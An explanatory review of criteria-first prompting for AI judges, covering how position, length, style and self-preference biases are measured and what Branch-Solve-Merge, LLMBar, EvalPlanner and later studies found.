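# Writing evaluation criteria before scoring: does it reduce bias in AI judges?

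## How an AI judge works and what it means to write the criteria first

An AI judge is a language model that grades text, most often the answers of other language models. To find out whether a new version of a chatbot is better than the old one, a developer can ask both a few thousand questions and have a third model decide which answers are better. People could do the same work, but it would take weeks and cost far more. Many published comparisons of models now rely on AI judges, and developers also use the judges' scores in training.

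AI judges' verdicts shift with things that have little to do with quality, such as the order of the answers, their length and whether they have headings. Criteria-first prompting is meant to reduce this bias. Before the judge scores anything, a person or the judge itself writes down what a good answer has to do, and the judge then scores against that text. The method needs only a longer prompt or a second call to the model, with no retraining.

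### Scores and comparisons

*A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) lists several ways to ask a model for a verdict, and two matter most here. In pointwise judging, the judge scores one answer on its own, say from 1 to 10. In pairwise judging, it compares two answers, labelled A and B, and picks the better one. Some pairwise prompts force a choice, while others allow a tie or two kinds of tie ("both good" and "both bad").

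Gu and colleagues report that models agree with people more closely when they compare two answers than when they score one. But in a comparison, one answer has to come first, and the order can sway the judge. A judge that scores a single answer avoids this problem, although length, formatting and authorship can still influence it.

### Four biases and how to measure them

**Position bias** is a preference for an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. To measure it, evaluators show the judge each pair of answers twice, swapping their order the second time. The order doesn't affect which answer is better, so if the judge's preference changes, at least one of its verdicts is wrong. Evaluators can count these reversals without knowing the correct verdict.

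flip rate = pairs on which the winner changes ÷ all pairs

A judge that always names the first answer has a flip rate of 100%. A judge that picks at random has a flip rate of about 50%, because the measure also counts random changes. Some verdicts change even when an evaluator sends exactly the same prompt again. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) therefore send each original prompt twice and subtract from the flip rate the share of verdicts that change on the repeat. They call the remainder the excess, which is zero for the random judge.

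**Length bias** is a preference for the longer answer when the extra length adds no quality. Because longer answers are often better, the usual measure is the share of human-judged pairs on which the judge picks the longer answer although people prefer the shorter. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested the small model GPT-4o-mini on pairs whose worse answer had been made to look attractive. The judge chose the longer answer in 40% of pairs, but the longer answer was better according to the human labels in only 13%, so at least 27% of the judge's verdicts wrongly chose the longer answer by that standard. On ordinary pairs the two figures were 55% and 56%. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, when annotators called a pair a tie but the judge picked a winner, it picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time.

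Xu and colleagues also prove that evaluators can't skip the human labels by collecting more verdicts. In their model, the chance that a judge prefers answer a, shown first, to answer b rises with

(quality of a − quality of b) + c × (length of a − length of b) + κ

where c is the judge's taste for length and κ its taste for the first position. Now raise the estimated quality of every answer in proportion to its length, and lower c to match. Every predicted verdict stays exactly the same, so the verdicts cannot show whether the judge likes length or the long answers are good. Position escapes the problem because evaluators can swap the order while the answers stay as they are. For length they need trusted labels, or the same content in a short and a long version.

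**Style bias** is a preference for formatting, such as headings and bullet points, when the content is the same. Here evaluators can produce the matched versions themselves and calculate a signed bias score, with the formatted version as the target:

signed bias score = P(judge prefers the target) − P(judge prefers the non-target)

A score of +1 means that the formatted version always wins, −1 that it always loses, and 0 that it wins as often as it loses. GPT-4o-mini scored +1, picking the formatted version in every matched pair that Xu and colleagues gave it. The same score can be used for length, with the longer version as the target. On that test GPT-4o-mini again chose the more elaborate version every time, but it marked down answers that the researchers had lengthened with obvious filler, so it seems to favor text that looks substantial.

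**Self-preference** is a judge's tendency to favour answers from itself or its own model family. It is hard to measure by counting how often a judge ranks its own answer first, because a strong model's answer may really be the best. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews several attempts to separate self-preference from answer quality. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) do this by comparing how different judges rank the same answer. Eight models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model had written them.

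answer rank bias = average rank from the seven outside judges − rank from the answer's own model

Rank bias is the average rank that outside judges give a model's answer minus the rank the model gives it. Rank 1 is the best, so a positive number means self-preference. If outside judges place an answer fifth on average and its own model places it third, the bias is +2. This measure can give a very different result from the share of competing answers that a model ranks below its own. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of their competitors, but the outside judges also put Opus first overall, and its rank bias was only 0.97 places. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own answers above just 18.8% of their competitors, which would suggest no self-preference, but it still placed them 0.32 places higher than the outside judges did.

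### Plan, then execution

Criteria-first prompting has two steps. In the planning step, someone writes an evaluation plan that states what to check in an answer, in what order and with what priority. In the execution step, the judge reads the plan together with the question and the answers, works through the checks and gives its verdict. A plan is called a rubric if it lists criteria, each with a scale or a yes/no test. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, distinguish rubrics by how fine-grained their criteria are. "How clear is the explanation, from 1 to 5?" leaves the judge far more discretion than "Does the answer name the year?"

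Versions of the method differ first in who writes the criteria. People can write one plan for a whole type of task, such as translation or mathematics (a hand-written plan). The judge can also write a plan for each question, either on its own (a self-written plan) or using the human guidance (a combined plan).

It also matters whether the writer has seen the answers. A response-blind plan is based on the question alone. A writer who has read both answers can aim the criteria at the points where they differ, but can also pick criteria that happen to suit the answer it already prefers. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested a step in which the judge writes after seeing the answers. People fixed four criteria in advance, and the judge analyzed both summaries in writing under each criterion before comparing them.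 Combined with the option to call a tie, this step cut the share of pairs whose verdict changed with the order of the summaries by 44 to 65% across all eight combinations of judge and prompt layout. Much of the gain came from ties. With both measures, the judges named the same winner in both orders on only 9 to 29% of pairs, and called a tie in both orders on more than half.

Finally, the judge can score all criteria in one pass or take them one at a time. A single pass is cheaper, but a good impression on one criterion may influence the rest. With separate scoring, the judge has to give a verdict even on criteria where the answers hardly differ. When Zarei and colleagues replaced one overall verdict with four separate ones and allowed no ties, order-dependence rose in seven of eight settings. For GPT-4o-mini with the article placed first, it rose from 28% to 74%. Lukassen and colleagues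 found a much smaller change when they split one question into six for "typed decision models", a new kind of judge that returns a probability for each option and writes no text. A model's average bias differed by at most 4.1 points across the three request formats they tried.

### Why it might work, and why it might not

The main argument for criteria-first prompting is that it settles what "better" means before the judge compares the answers. A judge that is only told to pick the better of two answers has to work that out while reading them, when length and layout are the easiest differences to notice. If the criteria already require, for example, the correct date and a reason for it, the judge has two things to check that do not depend on how an answer looks, and a person can review both decisions afterwards.

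A vague criterion can still let bias in by making it look like a legitimate judgment of quality. "Completeness" is the standard example, since a longer answer nearly always seems more complete. It was one of five criteria in the rubric that Ansari and colleagues used, and in their study an answer twice as long gained 0.59 points in rubric score and 1.31 places in rank. Some of that gain is surely deserved, because a longer medical answer may cover more of what a doctor needs. The comparison prompt that Lukassen and colleagues used has the same tension, since it lists "depth" and "level of detail" among the things to consider but a few sentences later instructs the judge to ignore length.

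It is also unclear what causes any improvement, because a judge that writes a plan writes more text before its verdict, and extra reasoning may help whatever it contains. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this. The researchers moved the correct option in multiple-choice exam questions from A to D and measured the gap in accuracy between the best and worst positions. For Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, the gap was 15.3 points when it answered directly and 5.1 when the prompt told it to think step by step. The gap fell from 12.1 to 2.7 for the far larger Qwen3-235B and from 8.1 to 1.5 for DeepSeek-V4, but stayed at 3.6 for GPT-5.2. Models that produce a long chain of reasoning before they answer showed almost no gap.

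Larger models also generally did better, but not always. On questions in Chinese, GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points even with step-by-step prompting. Exam questions have one right option, so these figures do not apply to pairs of free-form answers. But they suggest that a fair test of criteria-first prompting needs to compare it with a judge that reasons at similar length without criteria.

### An invented example

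The following example and its numbers are made up. Readers see two answers to the question "Which planet in the solar system has the shortest day?" and prefer the short one, which reads "Jupiter. It turns once in just under ten hours." The padded answer opens by calling the question fascinating, remarks that planets spin at different speeds, gives the same fact about Jupiter and then repeats it as a summary.

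Asked directly, the judge picks the padded answer and praises its "thorough explanation". Next, it writes a plan from the question alone:

1. The answer must name Jupiter. This check comes before all others.
2. If the answer gives the length of the day, the figure must be close to ten hours.
3. If both answers pass, prefer the one with fewer sentences that a reader could delete without losing information.

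Both answers pass the first two checks, and the short one wins on the third. Suppose the evaluator does the same for four more similar pairs, shows every pair in both orders, and finds that readers prefer the short answer each time. The table shows the judge's choices.

| Pair | Direct, short answer first | Direct, padded answer first | With plan, short answer first | With plan, padded answer first |
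|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Jupiter) | padded | padded | short | short |
| 2 | padded | padded | short | padded |
| 3 | short | padded | short | short |
| 4 | padded | padded | padded | padded |
| 5 | short | padded | short | short |

In direct judging, the winner changes on pairs 3 and 5, so the flip rate is 2 ÷ 5 = 40%. With the plan, it changes only on pair 2, so the rate is 20%. The padded answer wins 8 of the 10 direct verdicts and 3 of the 10 verdicts with the plan, so the share of verdicts that go to the longer answer against the readers' preference falls from 80% to 30%. The signed score for length falls from 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6 to 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. A perfect judge would score −1 here because readers always prefer the short answer. If readers had no preference, the ideal score would be zero.

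In pair 4, the judge picks the padded answer in both orders, with and without a plan, so the problem does not show up in the flip rate. Its plan may have included the line "gives a complete account of the subject".

### How large the biases are in late 2026

Much of the early research on criteria-first prompting used judges that are now old, and the newest ones behave differently. In October 2026, Lukassen and colleagues ran two judges from the time of GPT-4o and five current ones on the same prompts. They took most of their tests from CALM, a benchmark of judge biases from *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024). Each test changes one thing that should not affect the verdict. Except in the first row, the table gives the excess: how many more verdicts in 100 change than when the same prompt is simply run again.

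| Change to the prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Qwen3.8-27B | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers swapped (raw flip rate, %) | 41 | 26 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 15 | 15 |
| Answers swapped | 37 | 21 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Worse answer padded | 16 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Better answer padded | 7 | 4 | 13 | 19 | 14 | 10 | 17 |
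| One answer rewritten in an emotional tone | 17 | 30 | 31 | 38 | 29 | 35 | 35 |
| Fake citation added to the worse answer | 13 | 12 | 9 | 32 | 14 | 12 | 12 |
| Fake citation added to the better answer | 7 | 14 | 35 | 29 | 31 | 29 | 26 |
| Claim that most people prefer the worse answer | 15 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 3 |

Position bias has nearly disappeared in the three strongest new judges, even without an evaluation plan. The prompt included six general criteria, a request for a short explanation and a warning against position bias, but the old judges received the same prompt.

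However, most of these pairs contain one clearly better answer, and *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that a judge's inconsistency depends heavily on how close the two answers are. Zarei and colleagues tested harder pairs, using summaries of the same article cut to the same length. Their judges, models from 2024 and 2025 such as GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, flipped on 24 to 53% of pairs when they had to choose, usually towards the summary printed next to the article. The kind of text also seems to matter. Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favoured the second answer on the summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), but Xu and colleagues found it almost neutral on answers to factual questions. None of these studies tested GPT-6.1 Sol or its contemporaries on near-ties, so those models' low flip rates may not hold for such pairs.

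GPT-3.5 Turbo favored padded answers, but the new judges penalize them. When the better answer is padded, its share of verdicts falls by 10 to 19 points. However, CALM's padding is plain repetition, which is easier to spot than elaboration that looks like substance. Xu and colleagues found a strong preference for that kind of elaboration in cheap judges and almost none in GPT-5.1 (only three samples) and Claude Opus 4.8 (only one).

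Tone and citations have the biggest effects in the table. When the better answer was rewritten in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, its share of the new judges' verdicts fell by 55 to 77 points. It is debatable how much of this is bias. An angry rewrite can make an explanation less clear. The citations were made up, and some were implausible, so a judge may be right to distrust them.

Lukassen and colleagues tested neither formatting nor self-preference. Ansari and colleagues measured self-preference in eight models from 2026 and found it in all of them. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher in a list of eight than outsiders did. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the difference was 2.94 places. Naming the author of each answer hardly changed the result, which suggests that judges favour a familiar writing style more than they favour answers because they know they wrote them. Removing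 the five-criterion rubric also made little difference. On a sample of 100 questions, judges without it favoured their own answers by 1.26 places. This suggests that writing criteria first may not reduce self-preference, but the test was weak because judges with the rubric could ignore the scores they had just given when ranking the answers.

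## The first tests, in 2023: Branch-Solve-Merge and LLMBar

Two research groups tested criteria-first prompting on AI judges in 2023. One built a judging procedure called Branch-Solve-Merge and measured how much it reduced bias on ordinary chatbot answers. The other built LLMBar, a set of answer pairs designed to fool judges, and tried several prompts on it. Newer models have replaced the judges in both studies, so the exact scores are out of date. The comparisons between methods are still useful because they help separate the effect of writing criteria first from the effects of other changes that usually come with it.

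### The three steps

*Branch-Solve-Merge Improves Large Language Model Evaluation and Generation* (Saha, Levy and colleagues, 2023) split the judge's work into steps, using separate calls to the same model.

1. **Branch.** The model reads the question and writes a plan of up to five criteria, each with a name and a short note on how to check it.
2. **Solve.** The model reads the question, both answers and a single criterion, and scores each answer from 1 to 5 on that criterion alone. It does this in a fresh call for every criterion.
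3. **Merge.** The program adds up the scores, and the answer with the higher total wins. The researchers also built a version in which the model reads the separate scores and decides how to combine them, but plain addition worked well and they used it for all their published results.

The model writes the plan itself without seeing the answers, so they can't bias it. Saha and colleagues preferred this because people would otherwise have to design a plan for every kind of task, and might bring in their own biases. In their tests, the plans changed with the task. Common criteria were clarity, relevance and creativity for writing questions, and efficiency and correctness for coding questions.

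The program then repeats the scoring with the order of the answers swapped. An answer wins only if it scores higher both times, and any other result is a tie. For example, if answer A beats answer B by 19 points to 16 when A comes first but loses by 17 to 18 when B comes first, the final verdict is a tie.

This rule stops the order from deciding the winner, but it doesn't show which of two conflicting verdicts was right. If a judge's verdict flips on half of all pairs, at least half of all pairs will end in ties. The study's position bias figures therefore count how often the two runs disagreed, before the rule turned those disagreements into ties. With five criteria, the procedure needs ten scoring calls plus the planning, while a plain judge needs two calls to cover both orders.

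### Results on MT-Bench

The tests used MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories. Six chatbots had answered them, giving 300 pairs of answers per category, and human experts had voted on which answers were better. The table shows the results on the writing questions, the only category on which the researchers tried all four judges. Agreement is the share of human votes that the judge's verdict matches.

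| Judge | Agreement, direct | Agreement, Branch-Solve-Merge | Flip rate, direct (%) | Flip rate, Branch-Solve-Merge (%) | Length bias, direct (%) | Length bias, Branch-Solve-Merge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.39 | 0.41 | 62.3 | 48.3 | 54.9 | 53.4 |
| Vicuna-33B | 0.51 | 0.56 | 30.7 | 20.0 | 48.1 | 42.9 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 0.43 | 0.55 | 51.7 | 17.3 | 54.9 | 39.1 |
| GPT-4 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 17.3 | 17.0 | 39.1 | 36.8 |

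All four judges moved closer to the human votes, and the three weaker ones became much less sensitive to order. GPT-4, by far the best judge of the four, had a flip rate that fell by only one pair in 300. The first version of the paper, from October 2023, also reports GPT-4's results by turn. On opening questions, its flip rate rose from 18.7% to 21.3% and its length bias from 39.1% to 43.8%, while both fell on follow-up questions. Its agreement with people rose on both types of question.

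The Branch-Solve-Merge abstract reports a reduction in length and position bias of "up to 50%". That number comes from LLaMA-2-70B, which the researchers tested on all eight categories. The table compares LLaMA-2-70B with GPT-4 judging directly.

| Category | Flip rate, direct (%) | Flip rate, Branch-Solve-Merge (%) | GPT-4's flip rate, direct (%) | Length bias, direct (%) | Length bias, Branch-Solve-Merge (%) |
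|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 51.7 | 17.3 | 17.3 | 54.9 | 39.1 |
| Roleplay | 29.7 | 11.0 | 13.7 | 51.7 | 40.3 |
| Extraction | 70.7 | 31.3 | 15.0 | 51.8 | 40.2 |
| Science and technology | 59.3 | 10.3 | 13.7 | 55.3 | 44.7 |
| Humanities | 59.0 | 18.0 | 14.0 | 45.7 | 36.4 |
| Coding | 52.3 | 25.7 | 19.7 | 51.3 | 42.5 |
| Reasoning | 38.0 | 20.3 | 22.7 | 48.8 | 46.3 |
| Math | 45.7 | 17.7 | 19.0 | 50.6 | 34.8 |

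The biggest improvement was on science and technology questions, where the flip rate fell by 49 percentage points. That is a relative cut of 83%, so "50%" is not an exaggeration for this category, but it describes only position bias. Length bias fell by at most about 16 points in any category, and by 2.5 on reasoning questions. The judge had also been flipping more than half the time on the science and technology questions, so it had a lot of room to improve. On the same questions, its agreement with people rose from 0.46 to 0.72, level with GPT-4. Some of that gain may come from the swap rule, because when a judge flips less, fewer of its verdicts are counted as ties and it has more chances to match a human vote.

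### Length bias and GPT-4's own answers

Saha and colleagues measured length bias by counting how often the judge disagreed when people preferred the shorter of two answers. Their percentages for the writing questions are consistent with a sample of 133 such pairs. Random guessing would score 50% on this measure. LLaMA-2-70B's score fell from 54.9% to 39.1%, which could mean that length influenced its choices less, or that it had become better at telling good answers from bad ones. If its errors fell just as much on pairs where people preferred the longer answer, it had become more accurate in general, but the paper doesn't report those errors.

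The researchers warn that length bias is hard to isolate, because people also tend to like longer answers. They suggest that the method helps because length is at most one of several criteria in the plan. That seems optimistic, since "completeness" was among the most common criteria for both writing and coding, and a longer answer can also score higher on creativity or engagement.

To test self-preference, Branch-Solve-Merge used GPT-4 to judge pairs in which GPT-4 had written one of the answers. Agreement with people rose from 0.51 to 0.54, and length bias fell from 36.4% to 34.5%. The flip rate rose slightly, from 6.3% to 7.3%. The paper describes this as a reduction in bias but acknowledges that the test doesn't measure self-preference directly. GPT-4 gained the same three points in agreement on all writing questions, so nothing suggests that the plan helped more when GPT-4 was judging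 its own answers.

### How much of the gain came from the plan

Branch-Solve-Merge changes several things at once by having the judge write a plan, give scores, and consider the criteria one at a time. Saha and colleagues compared it with four simpler methods, again using LLaMA-2-70B on the writing questions. Every method judged each pair in both orders and used the same rule for ties, so swapping the order can't explain the differences in their results.

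| What the judge does | Agreement | Flip rate (%) | Length bias (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the better answer directly | 0.43 | 51.7 | 54.9 |
| Scores both answers in one call, without a plan | 0.45 | 30.0 | 48.9 |
| Writes a plan, then applies all of it in one call | 0.43 | 43.0 | 54.1 |
| Judges five times without a plan, and the majority wins | 0.52 | 35.7 | 48.1 |
| Writes a plan, then scores one criterion per call (Branch-Solve-Merge) | 0.55 | 17.3 | 39.1 |

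The plan alone lowered the flip rate by only 9 points, barely changed length bias and didn't improve agreement. Asking for scores instead of a verdict, without a plan, lowered the flip rate by more than twice as much.

The plan's small effect also varied by question type. On opening questions, it cut agreement from 0.53 to 0.43 and left the flip rate at about 42%. On follow-up questions, it raised agreement from 0.34 to 0.43 and cut the flip rate from 60.7% to 44.0%. The model has to follow a longer conversation to judge a follow-up, and a plan may help it focus on the request it is supposed to grade. One example plan in the paper, for a follow-up question, begins with "Adherence to Instructions".

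Most of the improvement came when the judge assessed each criterion separately. Flips fell from 43.0% to 17.3%, and agreement rose to 0.55. However, this method also produces five assessments instead of one, and averaging several noisy assessments makes any judge steadier. On a sample of 100 pairs, the flip rate was 22% with at most two criteria, 19% with three or four, and 12% with five, while agreement stayed between 0.50 and 0.53. The researchers attribute the drop in flips to lower variance. Repetition can't account for the whole improvement, though, because a majority vote over five plain judgments still flipped on 35.7% of pairs. Averaging five scores for each criterion lowered the flip rate by only 2 more points.

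The researchers never had the judge score answers to every question on the same five general criteria, one criterion at a time. The study therefore can't show whether it mattered that the model wrote its own criteria for each question.

### LLMBar's deceptive pairs

MT-Bench has a weakness as a test of bias. People often disagree about which answer is better, so it is hard to call a judge's preference a mistake. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, cite an agreement rate of 63% between MT-Bench's human annotators, where chance would give 50%.

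LLMBar contains 419 pairs of answers in which one follows the instruction and the other doesn't. When team members who hadn't built the set labelled 80 pairs, they agreed on 94%. One hundred pairs are "natural", meaning that the researchers took them from existing datasets and edited them until one answer was clearly better. The other 319, split into four subsets, are "adversarial", meaning that the wrong answer tends to look better than the right one.

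| Subset | Pairs | Where the wrong answer usually comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbor | 134 | A stronger writer's answer to a similar instruction from the same dataset | Asked for the surface area of a cube with sides of 4, it explains the general formula. The right answer is just "96". |
| GPTInst | 92 | ChatGPT's answer to an instruction that GPT-4 had altered | Asked what "smaller fish to fry" means, it explains "bigger fish to fry". |
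| GPTOut | 47 | GPT-4, asked to write something that looks correct but doesn't help | Asked to make up a nickname, it offers "Nickname". The right answer asks for a fact about the person first. |
| Manual | 46 | The researchers | Asked what happened in Catalonia on October 1, 2017, it describes the region at length and leaves out the referendum. |

To keep only hard pairs, the researchers had four ChatGPT judges compare the answers in each candidate pair in both orders, and dropped the pair if most of the eight verdicts were right. They then checked and corrected the rest by hand. ChatGPT's low scores on these pairs are therefore partly a result of the filtering. The researchers note that GPT-4 might have an advantage on GPTOut because it wrote the wrong answers there.

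Some wrong answers in LLMBar are longer, some are better formatted and some sound more confident. LLMBar's accuracy score therefore measures how well a judge resists attractive features in general, rather than isolating one bias.

### Rules written by people and criteria written by the judge

Zeng and colleagues first added three general rules to the prompt. The judge should put faithfulness to the instruction ahead of qualities such as helpfulness and detail, penalize answers that do more or less than the instruction asks, and avoid bias, including from the order of the answers. These rules form a short hand-written plan that is the same for every instruction.

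Next, LLMBar had the judge write its own criteria, called metrics. The judge reads the instruction, without the answers, and writes at most three questions in order of importance. For "Give three tips for staying healthy", GPT-4 wrote questions about whether there were exactly three tips, whether they were relevant and beneficial, and whether the answer avoided extra advice. The judge then reads these questions along with both answers and names a winner. It doesn't score the criteria separately or write down any reasoning.

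The rules stayed in the judging prompt, and two of them also appeared in the prompt for writing the criteria. The researchers therefore tested the judge's own criteria only in combination with the rules.

The table gives GPT-4's accuracy with each prompt, averaged over both orders. The flip rate covers the adversarial pairs.

| Prompt | Neighbor | GPTInst | GPTOut | Manual | Adversarial average | Flip rate | Natural |
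|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 64.2 | 76.6 | 76.6 | 75.0 | 73.1 | 11.0 | 93.5 |
| Rules | 78.7 | 86.4 | 77.7 | 80.4 | 80.8 | 9.0 | 95.5 |
| Rules and step-by-step reasoning | 75.0 | 83.2 | 74.5 | 73.9 | 76.6 | 12.4 | 94.5 |
| Rules and own criteria | 83.2 | 89.7 | 73.4 | 81.5 | 82.0 | 11.7 | 93.0 |
| Rules and own answer | 80.6 | 87.5 | 77.7 | 84.8 | 82.6 | 12.0 | 95.5 |
| Rules, own criteria and own answer | 85.4 | 89.7 | 72.3 | 83.7 | 82.8 | 11.8 | 96.0 |

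The three general rules raised adversarial accuracy by 7.7 points, and the judge's own criteria added 1.2 more. These figures weight all four subsets equally, even though Neighbor has almost three times as many pairs as GPTOut. If every pair counts equally, accuracy is about 71.2% with neither, 81.0% with the rules and 83.4% with both. The criteria then add 2.4 points, which is still much less than the rules add.

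The criteria also lowered agreement between the two orders from 91.0% to 88.3%, which erased the rules' small gain in consistency, and lowered accuracy on GPTOut from 77.7% to 73.4%. These drops amount to only seven more flipped pairs out of 319 and four more wrong verdicts out of 94.

The drop on GPTOut has a plausible explanation, though. In the Neighbor and GPTInst pairs, the wrong answer usually responds to a different request, so a judge can catch it with a specific question about the actual request. In GPTOut, the wrong answer responds to the right request but only appears to fulfil it. If the plan includes the question "Does the output provide a nickname?", the answer "Nickname" passes and the better answer fails.

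A plan might help only because the judge writes more text before deciding, and the row for step-by-step reasoning is a partial test of this. Free reasoning about the two answers made GPT-4 less accurate than the rules alone, and Zeng and colleagues noticed that the reasoning often favoured the more attractive answer. Criteria written before the judge saw the answers did better, by 5.4 points. The two conditions differ in length and in what the judge had read, but the result is evidence against the idea that any extra text improves accuracy.

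GPT-4 did slightly better when it wrote its own answer to the instruction and used that as a reference than when it wrote criteria, and combining the two added almost nothing. On some tasks the judge clearly needs an answer. In a side test with sums in base 9, GPT-4 was right in 21.3% of verdicts with only the rules, and in 93.5% when it also had criteria and its own answer. The researchers didn't test the two additions separately there, but a criterion such as "Is the sum correct?" is little use to a judge that hasn't worked out the sum.

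Zeng and colleagues also had GPT-4 score each answer alone, from 0 to 9. Counting equal scores as half right, accuracy on the adversarial pairs was 74.0% with the plain prompt, 80.8% with rules and 81.2% with rules and criteria. The main effect of the criteria was that GPT-4 gave the two answers different scores more often, on 86.9% of pairs, up from 81.7%.

### The weaker judges

The other judges repeat much of GPT-4's pattern on the adversarial pairs, at a lower level.

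| Judge | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, rules | Accuracy, rules and criteria | Flip rate, rules | Flip rate, rules and criteria | GPTOut accuracy, rules | GPTOut accuracy, rules and criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 73.1 | 80.8 | 82.0 | 9.0 | 11.7 | 77.7 | 73.4 |
| PaLM 2 | 60.7 | 65.2 | 66.1 | 27.9 | 29.3 | 59.6 | 55.3 |
| Falcon-180B | 47.6 | 51.4 | 50.2 | 61.8 | 68.3 | 54.3 | 47.9 |
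| ChatGPT (March 2023) | 39.0 | 40.5 | 42.4 | 49.4 | 57.0 | 51.1 | 47.9 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 32.6 | 37.1 | 38.3 | 28.0 | 29.0 | 56.4 | 51.1 |
| ChatGPT (June 2023) | 32.0 | 30.6 | 37.3 | 38.7 | 40.9 | 41.5 | 41.5 |

Adding criteria to the rules made five of the six judges more accurate overall, but all six flipped more often. Accuracy on GPTOut fell for five and stayed the same for the sixth. Each change is small, but a change in the same direction across six judges is harder to dismiss as chance than GPT-4's seven pairs, even though all six judged the same examples.

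Random guessing would score 50%, so several of these models were reliably wrong. With the plain prompt, LLaMA-2-70B chose the deceptive answer about two times in three. Its flip rate was only 24.7%, so it mostly picked the same wrong answer in both orders. Writing criteria first raised its accuracy by a few points, but it remained far below chance.

### Steadier judges and more accurate ones

By the end of 2023, there was decent evidence that a weak judge becomes much more consistent when it scores responses on its own criteria one at a time, but very little evidence that the criteria themselves caused the improvement. A strong judge became more accurate on deceptive pairs, mostly because of rules written by people. Criteria written by the judge improved its accuracy on those pairs a little and made its verdicts slightly less consistent. Neither paper tested scoring criteria separately on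 LLMBar's deceptive pairs, where a judge can be perfectly consistent and still wrong.

A year later, *ReIFE* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared 15 judging methods on 25 open models. One method, which resembled Branch-Solve-Merge, judged each aspect of quality in a separate call. It had the best average accuracy on MT-Bench and on LLMBar's natural pairs. On the adversarial pairs, it scored 42.3%, against 53.5% for a baseline prompt that Zeng and colleagues had designed, although it made the judges more consistent when the two answers swapped places. It probably scored lower on these pairs because an answer to the wrong question can still earn high marks for clarity, depth and style, and in a total or overall impression those marks can outweigh the more important failure to answer the right question.

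Self-written criteria applied in a single pass did better in the same comparison, with a score of 56.2% on the adversarial pairs. But they didn't raise the best score by any judge, which was 82.1% with criteria and 83.1% with the baseline prompt.

Researchers still use LLMBar. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), for example, applies it to five newer open models. Hand-written instructions also remain hard to beat. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 older open models, which averaged 61.7% on the adversarial pairs with LLMBar's basic prompt. Having the judge write both criteria and a reference answer raised this to 67.4%. A better hand-written prompt, which also told the judge to consider factual accuracy and wordiness, reached 67.8% without either step. On MT-Bench, however, this prompt scored lower than the basic one,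 at 70.9% compared with 74.6%. This suggests that instructions that protect a judge from padded answers can also make it too harsh on answers that people like.

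## EvalPlanner: training a judge to write its own plan

The criteria-first prompts of 2023 relied on the planning ability a model already had. In *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge*, Saha, Li and colleagues (2025) trained that ability instead. Their method, EvalPlanner, turns an open model from Meta's Llama family into a judge that writes an evaluation plan, follows it and picks the better of two answers. The trained judges were far more accurate than the models they started from, but the paper gives much less evidence about bias.

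### Why a list of criteria wasn't enough

Saha and colleagues argue that different questions need different kinds of evaluation. A judge has to weigh relevance and clarity when grading an essay, but check every step when grading a mathematical solution. Like Branch-Solve-Merge, EvalPlanner has the model write a plan for each question. But the researchers object to the fixed form of earlier self-written plans, because a plan that has to be a list of criteria can't include a worked solution or a set of test cases.

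Their planning prompt therefore doesn't prescribe a format for the plan. It contains the question, a request for a plan and a note that the plan may include a reference answer. For a coding problem, the trained judge wrote test inputs with their expected outputs. For a geometry problem, it worked out the answer, 76 degrees, and then listed accuracy, completeness and relevance as criteria.

In one published example, the plan counts against the longer answer. The task is to give the name and type of a restaurant, based on a text about a French pub called The Phoenix. One answer gives only the name and "pub", while the other adds the location and price. The plan includes a check for unrequested information, and the shorter answer wins. The plan also includes a reference answer that gives the type as "French pub", so the judge makes a debatable deduction from both answers for leaving out "French".

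Open-ended plans can also add requirements that nobody asked for. The coding problem concerns strings of balanced brackets, but the plan includes tests with unbalanced ones and requires the program to report an error. A longer program with unnecessary error handling would pass more of these tests.

### The training loop

The method needs pairs of answers with a known winner, but no human verdicts and no examples of good plans.

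1. The researchers build a better and a worse answer to each question. For 17,588 questions from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, a model rewrites the question and answers the rewritten version, which gives a worse answer to the original. For 4,141 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, the worse answer is a solution with the wrong result.
2. The model reads the question alone and writes five plans.
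3. The model then reads both answers and carries out each plan eight times, four times with each answer first. Every question now has 40 chains, each with a plan, an execution and a verdict.
4. A chain counts as right if its verdict names the known winner. Nobody grades the plan or the reasoning.
5. On 5,000 of the questions, the model learns the format by imitating one right chain per question.
6. On the same questions, direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the model so that right chains become more probable relative to wrong ones.
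7. The improved model writes new plans and executions for the remaining 17,000 or so questions, and the researchers run DPO again.

Four in five training pairs come from WildChat, so they mostly reward the judge for noticing that a response answers a different request. LLMBar's GPTInst pairs test the same skill.

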